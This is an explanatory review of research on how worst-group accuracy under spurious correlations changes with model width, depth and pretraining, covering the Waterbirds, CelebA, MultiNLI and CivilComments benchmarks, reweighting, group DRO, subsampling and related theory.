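# How worst-group accuracy changes with model width, depth and pretraining scale

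## What is worst-group accuracy, and what counts as a bigger model?

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. The usual example is a photograph of a waterbird on a land background, such as a mallard in a forest. Most photographs of waterbirds have water behind the bird, so a classifier that relies only on the background can get most of them right, but it will label the mallard a landbird. Such photographs are rare, so these mistakes barely change the average accuracy, and a developer who looks only at the average will miss them.

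The same thing happens in medicine, where more is at stake. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites pneumothorax detectors that relied on the drain and did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated, the people a detector is meant to find.

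Researchers disagree about whether such failures shrink or grow as models get bigger. Average accuracy usually rises with size. Experiments in 2020 found that size hurt worst-group accuracy, but later ones mostly did not. Part of the disagreement is about what "bigger" means and which training method is used.

### Groups and the worst of them

Each example in these datasets has an input *x* (the photograph), a label *y* (waterbird or landbird) and an attribute *a* (water or land in the background). The attribute is *spurious* if it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *core feature*, here the shape of the bird, determines the label. A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the *majority groups*,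 because their backgrounds match their labels. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*.

For a classifier *h*, the accuracy on a group *g* is the probability that *h* gives the right label to an example from that group. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum over the set of all groups, $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\text{Acc}_g(h) = P\big(h(x) = y \mid g\big), \qquad \text{WGA}(h) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g(h)$$

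Many papers report worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is the sum $\sum_g w_g \, \text{Acc}_g(h)$, where the weight $w_g$ is normally the group's share of the training data.

Those weights are what hide the problem. Take the real training counts of the Waterbirds dataset and a hypothetical classifier that leans on the background but not entirely:

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
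|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 60% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 40% |

The average accuracy is 96.4% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. Raising the last row from 40% to 90% would add only about 0.6 points to the average. A classifier that classified birds by the background alone would still average 95.0%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

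Real classifiers come close to this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, to tell blond from non-blond celebrities. Its accuracy on new images was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, so it had fitted the rare cases but still misclassified most new ones of the same kind.

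Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the spurious attribute in advance and label it, at least in the test data. A classifier can therefore have high worst-group accuracy on the named groups and still fail badly on a group that nobody thought of.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on model size comes from four datasets. The training-set counts below are from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

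| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Blond or not? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | A negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |
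| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned (4.7%) |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and their co-authors made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another (ocean or lake, bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, they put half of each kind on each background so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. When they computed average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training set.

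In the other three datasets, the cues were already in the data, and they differ a lot in strength. In CelebA, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. The cue in CivilComments is much weaker, with 16% of the comments that mention an identity being toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. A classifier that used only the identity cue would do badly even on average, whereas one that used only the background in Waterbirds would do very well on average.

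The words "majority" and "minority" also fit some datasets, such as Waterbirds, better than others. In CelebA, the largest group is non-blond women (71,629 images), for whom the cue "woman, therefore blond" fails, and only blond men are really scarce. This affects methods that discard data, because what they discard depends on which group is scarce.

CivilComments comes in two versions whose scores are not comparable. The original, in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that shift between training and use, scores a model on eight demographic groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The version in the table combines all the identities into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups. Pham and colleagues also use a second CelebA task, predicting whether a person is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute. Its smallest group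 has 4,516 images.

### Ways for a model to grow

*Width* is the number of units in each layer, or the number of channels in an image network. *Depth* is the number of layers. Connecting two layers of *k* units each takes *k*² weights, so doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters, while doubling its depth roughly doubles them.

The third way is to use more pretraining data, which can change what a network learns before fine-tuning without changing its shape or number of parameters. *Pretraining* is training on a large general dataset before training on the task itself. The dataset might be ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, or books and Wikipedia for a language model. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on the task. A network trained *from scratch* has no pretraining and starts from random weights.

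In practice, width and depth change together, because researchers mostly use published model families, and developers scale several things at once. In the sizes that LaBonte and colleagues use, the image family ConvNeXt-V2 grows from 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters, as the base width rises from 40 to 128 channels and the largest of the four stages goes from 6 to 27 blocks. The language model BERT goes from 2 layers of width 128 to 12 layers of width 768. If worst-group accuracy changes along either family, that alone doesn't show whether width or depth caused it.

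Some comparisons within the ResNet family change only depth. ResNet18 and ResNet34 have the same widths, as do ResNet50, 101 and 152. Between ResNet34 and ResNet50, however, the type of block changes and the channel count at the output of each stage quadruples. Parameters increase only from 21.3 million to 23.5 million, so parameter count is a poor measure of this change.

Pretraining data can confound comparisons of model size, because developers usually train larger models on more data. A small old model and a large new one therefore differ in parameters, data and often training recipe. LaBonte and colleagues' comparison of BERT models avoids this problem because every size has the same pretraining text. Pham and colleagues varied the factors separately. They changed depth from ResNet18 to ResNet152, shrank ResNet18 to a quarter, a half and three quarters of its normal width, and compared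 pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch.

Some studies define model size differently. For one experiment in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) froze a pretrained ResNet18, multiplied its output by a random matrix, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. "Model size" there is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000, while the ResNet18 stayed the same size.

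### Interpolation

A model *interpolates* its training set when it gets every training example right. The *interpolation threshold* is the model size at which this first happens, and a model large enough to interpolate is *overparameterised*. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) give a rule of thumb for the threshold: one parameter per training example, multiplied by the number of classes when there are more than two. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes and found the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, as the rule predicts.

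So a model is overparameterised only relative to a dataset. By this rule, a model would need something like a billion parameters to be overparameterised on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A ResNet34 has 21.3 million, which is far too few for ImageNet but thousands of times the threshold for the 4,795 images of Waterbirds. Training matters too, since a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping can keep even a very large network from fitting every training example.

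Average accuracy often keeps improving past the threshold because a larger model can fit the same training examples in many more ways, and the usual training methods tend to settle on a smooth fit, which does better on new data. Belkin and colleagues show this with a curve through ten points. With 40 random features, the curve is jagged and its coefficients have a large norm, about 695. With 4,000, it passes through the same points but looks much smoother, and the norm falls to about 159. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model could represent almost anything, but simpler solutions that fit the data are preferred.

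The error on new data often peaks at the threshold, where there is barely one way to fit all the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak is not expected under early stopping and generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the second descent does not guarantee that a larger model is better, and according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory of the curve is still missing. All of this work concerns average error. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training data are on water, a smooth fit to that data may still fit the other 5% poorly.

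### Training objectives

What a model does with its size depends on what its training minimises. Five methods come up again and again.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training examples. It does not use groups, so on Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land have about 1% of the weight in that average.

*Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of the training data in that example's group, so that every group counts equally. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4.

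Group distributionally robust optimisation (*group DRO*) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in the group and ℓ for the loss on one example. In practice the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so the weights move during training instead of following from group size.

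*Subsampling* randomly discards examples from the larger groups, once before training, until all groups are the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of 4,795 images.

*Class-balancing* evens out the classes but not the groups, so it needs no group labels. It works by weighting the loss, drawing the rare class more often or discarding examples of the common class. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds cuts their number from 3,682 to 1,113, and as a side effect reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

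The names of data-balancing methods vary between papers, which causes confusion. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for drawing rare examples more often. LaBonte and colleagues call that "upsampling", and use "upweighting" for multiplying the loss and "subsetting" for discarding data. Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective on average over the random draws, but subsetting does not, because it removes information.

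Interpolation also reduces the differences between objectives. Once a model fits every training example with near-zero loss, every group's loss is near zero too, so ERM, reweighting and group DRO have almost nothing left to reduce. In the 2019 experiments on CelebA, group DRO with ordinary settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. When a strong penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every example, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. On Waterbirds, though, group DRO was already ahead with ordinary settings, 76.9% to 60.0%. Subsampling works differently because it changes which examples the model has to fit.

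Worst-group accuracy also depends on how researchers pick the learning rate, the weight penalty and when to stop training, a detail papers often bury. They can pick whatever gives the best average accuracy on held-out data or whatever gives the best worst-group accuracy, but only the second needs group labels for that data. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven training methods and found that picking without those labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, averaged over the four benchmarks. After a wide search with group labels, they got a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% for plain ERM on CelebA, using the same pretrained ResNet50 that scored 41.1% in 2019.

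## Why did the first experiments find that bigger models do worse?

The claim that bigger models do worse dates to 2020, when Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy fell while average accuracy rose. Every model in that comparison used reweighting. With ordinary training (ERM), worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. The experiments therefore show only that reweighting helped small models and stopped helping once models were large enough to interpolate the training data.

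### The two experiments

The CelebA experiment used a ResNet10, an image network with ten layers, and varied its width from 1 to 96, on a scale where an ordinary ResNet has a width of 64. The network of width 1 was too small to fit every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.6% on the training images and 74.4% on new ones. Wider networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group accuracy on new images fell below 40%.

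For Waterbirds, the model was a logistic regression on random features from a frozen ResNet18, and only the number of features changed. The best worst-group accuracy was 73.4%, with 90 features. The best model that interpolated the training data reached 57.6%.

One of the two experiments used features from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining alone did not stop bigger models from doing worse there, but only the final classifier was trainable, so the pretrained network could not adapt to the task.

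| Training method and model size | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, best small model | 74.4% (width 1) | 73.4% (90 features) |
| Reweighting, interpolating models | below 40% | 57.6% at best |
| ERM, any size | below 50% | about 56% |

The ERM results in the bottom row are easy to overlook because the paper's main figures show only reweighted models. Under ERM, larger models had better average accuracy, up to 95.4% on CelebA at width 96 and 95.8% on Waterbirds with 6,000 features, but their worst-group accuracy stayed near or below the 50% expected from random guessing. Choosing a bigger model under ERM therefore neither helped nor hurt the worst group.

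Accuracy suffered most on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. The large models had fitted every training example from these groups, but what they learned did not carry over to new examples. A large model could instead learn the shape of a bird, as the small models apparently did, and then fit the remaining exceptions one by one.

When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, the large reweighted models no longer fitted every training example, and their worst-group accuracy improved a lot. A small model was still best on CelebA, but larger models now did better on Waterbirds, at least up to 10,000 features. The stronger penalty did not help ERM models, whose worst-group accuracy stayed the same or got worse. So the harm in the 2020 experiments came from combining reweighting with interpolation (fitting every training example), and size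 mattered mainly because it made interpolation possible.

### A simulation with two controls

Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built an artificial dataset in which they could set the strength of the misleading cue. It has 3,000 training examples. Each has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either 1 or −1, and 200 input numbers. A hundred of those numbers are noisy readings of the label (the core features) and the other hundred are noisy readings of the attribute (the spurious features):

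$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I)$$

In the standard setting, the noise variance is 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones. The average of a hundred core features has a standard deviation of 1 around a true value of 1 or −1, so even the best possible classifier using only the core features gets only about 84% of labels right. The average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it almost always identifies the spurious attribute correctly. That attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples.

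The model was again a reweighted logistic regression on random features, and the simulation reproduced the pattern found with the photographs. An underparameterised model had the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 45%. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. When the researchers removed the information from the spurious features by centring them on zero, larger models no longer did worse, and an overparameterised model had the best worst-group accuracy. This is good evidence that the spurious features cause the drop in accuracy, since the groups in this dataset differ in nothing else.

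The first factor is the majority fraction, the share of examples in which the attribute matches the label. At 90%, increasing model size lowers worst-group accuracy, and the harm grows as the fraction rises. The attribute carries no information about the label when the fraction is 50%, and overparameterised models then have higher worst-group accuracy than every underparameterised one.

The other variable is the ratio of spurious to core information, $r = \sigma^2_{\text{core}} / \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, which is 100 in the standard setting. The higher the ratio, the easier the attribute is to read compared with the label. The researchers changed it by adding noise to the spurious features only, which leaves the best achievable worst-group accuracy unchanged. Small models beat large ones only when the ratio was about 1 or more. Raising it further hardly affected the small models but made the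 large ones steadily worse.

In the simulation, bigger models had worse worst-group accuracy only when the minority groups were small enough and the spurious features had little enough noise. Otherwise, bigger models had better worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy improved with size in every setting.

### Counting memorised examples

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A model *memorises* an example when it gets that example right by using a quirk, such as random noise in the input, that doesn't help with any other example. A model that interpolates must memorise every example that its general rule gets wrong.

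Take 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in minority groups. Suppose the spurious feature reveals the attribute perfectly and the core feature points to the wrong label 16% of the time, as in the simulation. There are two simple ways to fit all 1,000 examples:

| General rule | Examples to memorise, 50 in the minority | Examples to memorise, 300 in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the spurious feature | 50 | 300 |
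| Follow the core feature | about 159 | about 159 |

With 50 minority examples, the model has to memorize fewer training examples if it follows the spurious feature than if it follows the core feature. It then gets new majority examples right and nearly all new minority examples wrong, although it classified every minority example in the training set correctly. With 300 minority examples, following the core feature requires less memorization, and the model is about 84% accurate on every group. The switch happens when the minority share reaches about 16%, the error rate of the core feature.

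A small model can't memorise the training set, so this comparison doesn't apply to it. Training minimises the errors that remain, and reweighting changes how much each one counts. The 50 minority examples carry half of the total weight, so a model that relied on the spurious feature would have a weighted training error of 50%, compared with 16% if it relied on the core feature. Reweighting works on small models because it makes the core feature the better way to reduce training error.

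The count is also roughly right when the spurious feature is noisy. With 10% of examples in the minority, as in the simulation, it predicts a switch at a spurious-to-core ratio of about 2, whereas the switch in the simulation happens at around 1. An exact match would be surprising, because a real model can blend the two features instead of choosing one.

### From the count to a theorem

To analyse this mathematically, the researchers replaced the random features with a simpler linear model. Each input has one number for the core feature, one for the spurious feature and *N* that are pure noise. Increasing *N* makes the model bigger but adds only room for memorisation.

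Once *N* is much larger than the number of examples, the model can fit all of them, and reweighting stops mattering. The logistic loss on a well-fitted example is about $e^{-m}$, where *m* is the example's *margin*, a measure of how firmly the model places it on the correct side. Multiplying that loss by 86, the weight of a waterbird on land, has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 86, or about 4.5. But when the model can fit every example and has no weight penalty, training keeps increasing its weights and every margin grows without limit, so a fixed reduction of 4.5 eventually makes no difference.

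ERM and reweighting therefore end at the same place, the *max-margin classifier*, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The Waterbirds results fit this well: interpolating models reached 57.6% at best with reweighting, and ERM models about 56%. Up to scaling, the max-margin classifier is also the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

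$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i$$

In a space with very many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which changes the output on that example and barely affects the others. If $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the squared length of a typical noise vector, changing the output on one example by *c* increases $\|w\|^2$ by about $c^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

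Sagawa and colleagues then compare the cost of the two routes. For models that ignore the core feature, there is a solution with

$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

and every solution that ignores the spurious feature has

$$\|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, *n* is the total number of examples, and the γs are positive constants. The size of the weights needed to rely on the spurious feature grows only with the number of minority examples, while the size needed to rely on the core feature grows with the whole dataset. When the minority is a small enough fraction of the data, the model relies on the spurious feature because that takes smaller weights.

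The full theorem covers blends of the two features as well. For a large enough *N*, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third, with high probability, if these conditions hold:

- at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and at least 100 minority examples
- a core feature with a noise variance of at least 1
- a spurious feature with a noise variance of at most $1/(16 \log 100\,n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples
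- noise vectors with $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, so that memorising is not too cheap

With no noise features (*N* = 0), the reweighted model's worst-group accuracy is above 75%. This part of the theorem assumes a spurious feature with no noise, a core noise variance of exactly 1, the same 2,000-to-1 ratio and a dataset that grows without limit.

Together, these extreme conditions require at least 200,000 majority examples and, with that many, a spurious feature whose noise variance is less than 0.4% of the core feature's. Waterbirds has about 19 majority examples for each minority example, and the simulation has 9.

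Much of the gap comes from loose bounds in the proof. When the model relies on the spurious feature, that feature pushes each minority example towards the wrong label, so the noise has to supply an output of about 2.6 to reach a margin of 1. This adds about $6.8/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ per example to the squared weight norm, whereas the proof counts a majority example as memorised when it adds only $0.81/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. With these constants, the proof can guarantee that the model memorises at most 0.5% of the majority only if the minority is tiny, and it needs that guarantee to show that the model relies on the spurious feature. The same effect appeared in the simulation at 9 to 1, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for where the boundary lies.

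The researchers also point out that their setting assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. A network might instead favour the spurious feature because it is simpler to compute, even when the core feature is perfectly reliable.

### Later theory on model size

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) test such a case in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their setup is nearly the same, with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features, but the core and spurious features are almost noise-free and the spurious one is five times as large. With 1,000 examples, about 100 of them in the minority, following the core feature would require almost no memorisation, so by the count the model should clearly favour it. But worst-group accuracy falls as they add noise features, because the model uses the noise to fit the minority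 examples and relies on the spurious feature for the rest.

The explanation lies in the size of the weights. A feature that is five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, so the smallest solution makes heavy use of it. In general, Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data in direction *k* and $v_k$ is how much the classifier uses that direction after rescaling. Directions with a large variance are cheap to use. *Whitening* the data, which rescales it so that every direction has the same variance, removes this advantage. In their simulation, it gives nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there are fewer noise features than examples, and it still beats ordinary training by a wide margin beyond that.

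Whitening also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points for a linear classifier on the features of a fine-tuned ResNet50. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, perhaps because a negation word is not a simple cue in this sense. So a large model might follow a misleading cue because of the cue's scale as well as the memorisation count.

The theorem compares a model with no spare capacity to one with a vast amount. It doesn't cover the sizes in between or show whether ERM gets worse with size. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) study ERM in regression, where the model predicts a number, and assume that the majority and minority follow different linear rules. The model fits random features, and they calculate the minority group's squared error as the number of features grows beyond the number of examples.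 The error falls or stays level, whatever the size of the majority and however different the two rules are.

Maity and colleagues found that size helps the minority in random-features regression, which seems to contradict the 2020 result, but their finding depends on the choice of model. They had started with plain linear regression, where the minority did worse with size when the data had little noise. They moved to random features partly because the linear result did not match the experiments of Pham and colleagues. When they simulated classification instead of regression, size helped the minority if the rules linking inputs to labels in the two groups pointed in broadly similar directions, and harmed it if they pointed in opposing directions. The 2020 experiments were all classification, so the regression result does not contradict them, but it does show that size does not always harm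 the minority, even in simple models.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, also study ERM in regression, but they measure reliance on the misleading cue directly. Their example is a photograph of a boat against a blue background. They replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If the output still varies with that label, the model is using the background.

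Linear regression with no weight penalty learns no spurious correlation on average, provided that there are more examples than input dimensions. Adding a penalty makes it learn some, and the penalty that gives the best average error lies in the range where reliance on the cue is still rising. They then prove that a random-features model much wider than its training set behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when nobody has added one. With *n* examples and an input of 2*d* numbers, half core and half spurious, the hidden penalty is

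$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n} \cdot \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

where the last fraction measures how far the model's activation function is from a straight line. For the common tanh function with *d* = 400 and *n* = 2,000, it comes to about 0.05, which is enough for the model to pick up the cue. For an almost linear function, it is about 0.005, and the model hardly uses the cue at all.

This formula does not include the number of random features, so although a very wide model can be worse than a linear one, making it even wider changes nothing. This fits the ERM results of 2020, in which worst-group accuracy was poor but didn't get steadily worse with size, and the finding that a stronger penalty did not help ERM models. However, the theory doesn't cover reweighting, and a covariance in a regression problem is only indirectly related to worst-group accuracy.

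The 2020 theorem applies only to the max-margin classifier, so it leaves open whether another way of fitting all the data would avoid the problem. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) shows that for some linear problems, every way of fitting all the data fails. The learner sees data from two environments, such as two hospitals, in which the spurious feature has different strengths. The paper measures accuracy in the worst case over every strength the feature could have, including a complete reversal.

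In some settings, every method that fits all the training data with a positive margin provably has a worst-case accuracy of at most 50%, with probability at least 99%. These settings do have a classifier that fits all the training data and ignores the spurious feature, but the data don't contain enough information to tell it apart from the other classifiers that fit. A two-stage method that doesn't fit all the training data succeeds in the same settings.

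Like the 2020 theorem, this one shows only that bad settings exist. The feature strengths are chosen to produce the failure, and the number of input dimensions must be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. The result can hold even with equal numbers of examples from both environments, but the spurious feature must then be close to uninformative in one of them, so it still correlates with the label overall. The theorem does not apply to data from which that correlation has been removed.

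### Discarding data reverses the trend

Subsampling makes all groups the same size, so the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. In the example with 1,000 training examples and 50 in the minority, it would leave 100 examples, half of them in the minority. A model that relied on the spurious feature would then have to memorise 50 examples, whereas one that relied on the core feature would have to memorise about 16. The model would therefore learn the core feature, and there is no reason to expect a larger model to do worse.

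Sagawa and colleagues found that, with subsampling, bigger models had better worst-group and average accuracy on all three of their datasets. On CelebA, an overparameterised network trained on 3.4% of the images, about 5,500, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. The best reweighted network, trained on all 162,770, reached 74.4%. Their average accuracies were almost the same, 88.9% and 88.7%. Subsampling also needed little tuning, since the large models did reasonably well under most strengths of weight penalty.

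Subsampling lowers average accuracy. The widest ERM network averaged 95.4% on CelebA, 6.5 points more than the subsampled one. Some of that difference arises because the subsampled network no longer exploits a cue that usually works, but discarding 97% of the photographs probably lowers accuracy too. The researchers regarded this as a tension, because a large model and the full training set each improved average accuracy, but they found no way to combine the two without hurting the worst group.

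Later theory supports subsampling for large models, but not in every case. In the regression model of Maity and colleagues, subsampling helps most when the groups follow very different rules and the majority group is large. When the rules are similar, subsampling discards examples that would have been useful to both groups, and it can do slightly worse than ERM in very large models.

For models below the interpolation threshold, reweighting can be the better choice. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse a linear classifier with *d* features and *n* examples, where *d*/*n* lies between 0 and 1. They study two classes instead of groups, so their results are about the accuracy of the worst class. The usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of the class sizes, but they show that this is too small unless there are far more examples than features. If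 π₊ is the rare class's share of the data, π₋ the common class's share and δ = *d*/*n*, the weight that equalises the two error rates under squared loss is

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the right one is 7. If the classes are reasonably far apart (a signal strength of 2 in their model), the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give a worst-class accuracy of about 94.5% with a weight of 7 and about 90.9% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it discards examples, which raises the number of features per example, δ, from 0.2 to 0.5.

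The formula stops working when δ reaches 2π₊. Beyond that point, no weight is large enough to equalise the two classes, even though the model is still too small to interpolate. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, this happens when there are fewer than 50 examples per feature. A ResNet50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, so retraining that layer with reweighting would need more than 100,000 examples to equalise the classes at this imbalance.

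## Does it matter whether a network is made wider or deeper?

In their 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues varied width but not depth. They widened the network itself only on CelebA, where it was a ResNet10, although LaBonte and colleagues describe the experiments as a result about wider ResNet18s on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

A year later, Pham and colleagues varied both width and depth and found much the same trend in worst-group accuracy for each. Starting from pretrained rather than random weights mattered more.

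### The Berkeley experiments

Pham and colleagues used ordinary training (ERM) throughout because their study was aimed at developers who don't know which group each example belongs to. They used four tasks: Waterbirds, the hair-colour and lipstick tasks from CelebA, and MultiNLI.

To vary depth, they used ResNets with 18, 34, 101 and 152 layers, several sizes of BERT, and VGG, an older family of image networks without connections that skip layers. To vary width, they used ResNet18 at four widths, BERT, and MobileNet, a family of small image networks designed for phones. They trained the ResNets and BERT models from both pretrained and random weights, but VGG and MobileNet only from pretrained weights.

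The researchers trained every network until it got all or nearly all of its training examples right, then averaged each group's error over the last ten passes through the data. A single unusually good pass therefore could not decide a result, and they did not use group labels to choose when to stop training. To get 95% confidence intervals, they also reshuffled the examples between the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions in each, and retrained the networks.

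| What grew | Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA, both tasks | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of ResNet and VGG | Pretrained | Rises | Flat | – |
| Width of ResNet18 and MobileNet | Pretrained | Rises | Flat | – |
| Depth and width of BERT | Pretrained | – | – | Rises |
| Depth of ResNet, width of ResNet18 | Random | Flat | Flat | – |
| Depth and width of BERT | Random | – | – | Flat |

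The entries show how worst-group accuracy changes as the model grows. It doesn't fall in any row, and the trend was the same for width and depth wherever the researchers tried both.

The pretrained networks also did significantly better than the ones trained from scratch. Some of the flat curves from scratch may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of size. A network trained on only 4,795 bird photographs, or 200,000 English sentence pairs, may have such low worst-group accuracy that it has little room to fall. CelebA is a better test because it has 162,770 photographs, and the curves from scratch were flat there too.

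A pretrained ResNet152 has more capacity to fit the bird photographs than a pretrained ResNet18, and it has usually learned more from ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch differ only in capacity. Since extra capacity did not help them, the gains of the larger pretrained networks probably came from better pretrained features. Pham and colleagues suggest only that pretraining may be a factor.

The image networks did not all have the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It was 0.01 for ResNets of varying depth trained from scratch and 0.0005 for the pretrained ones. There are good reasons for the difference, since a high learning rate can wipe out pretrained features and a low one can leave a new network undertrained, but it means the two groups differ in more than their starting weights. For BERT, Pham and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight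 penalty and number of passes through the data for models with and without pretraining, and the pretrained models still improved with size while the others did not.

### How large was the gain on Waterbirds?

Pham and colleagues write that a pretrained ResNet152 lowers the worst-group error on Waterbirds by "approximately 18.39%" compared with a pretrained ResNet18. They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the ResNet18's error, which would be very different reductions.

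The paper's only ERM score for Waterbirds is a worst-group accuracy of 39.47%, in a table that does not name the network. If that score belongs to the ResNet18, a gain of 18.39 percentage points would bring the ResNet152 to 57.9%. Cutting the 60.53% error by 18.39% would instead add 11.1 points, bringing it to 50.6%.

Elsewhere in their introduction, they describe a gap between average and worst-group accuracy as "40 to 60%", where they clearly mean percentage points, so they probably mean points here too. Either way, a model with eight times as many layers would still misclassify more than 40% of the waterbirds on land.

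### What the results contradict

These results conflict very little with the 2020 paper, where increasing model size did harm only under reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use. Given the 2020 ERM results, one would expect their flat curves for models trained from scratch, and the abstract of the published version of their paper limits the earlier harm to "the fixed reweighing regime".

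They also reran the 2020 designs under ERM. With large models, worst-group accuracy was close to 50% on Waterbirds and on the hair-colour task, which agrees with the earlier work. It approached 70% on the lipstick task, which the 2020 study did not include. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose as they added random features, then stayed around 50% beyond a thousand features.

The new finding is the gain from pretrained networks when all their weights are fine-tuned. This gain could not have appeared in the 2020 results because the ResNet18 used there was frozen.

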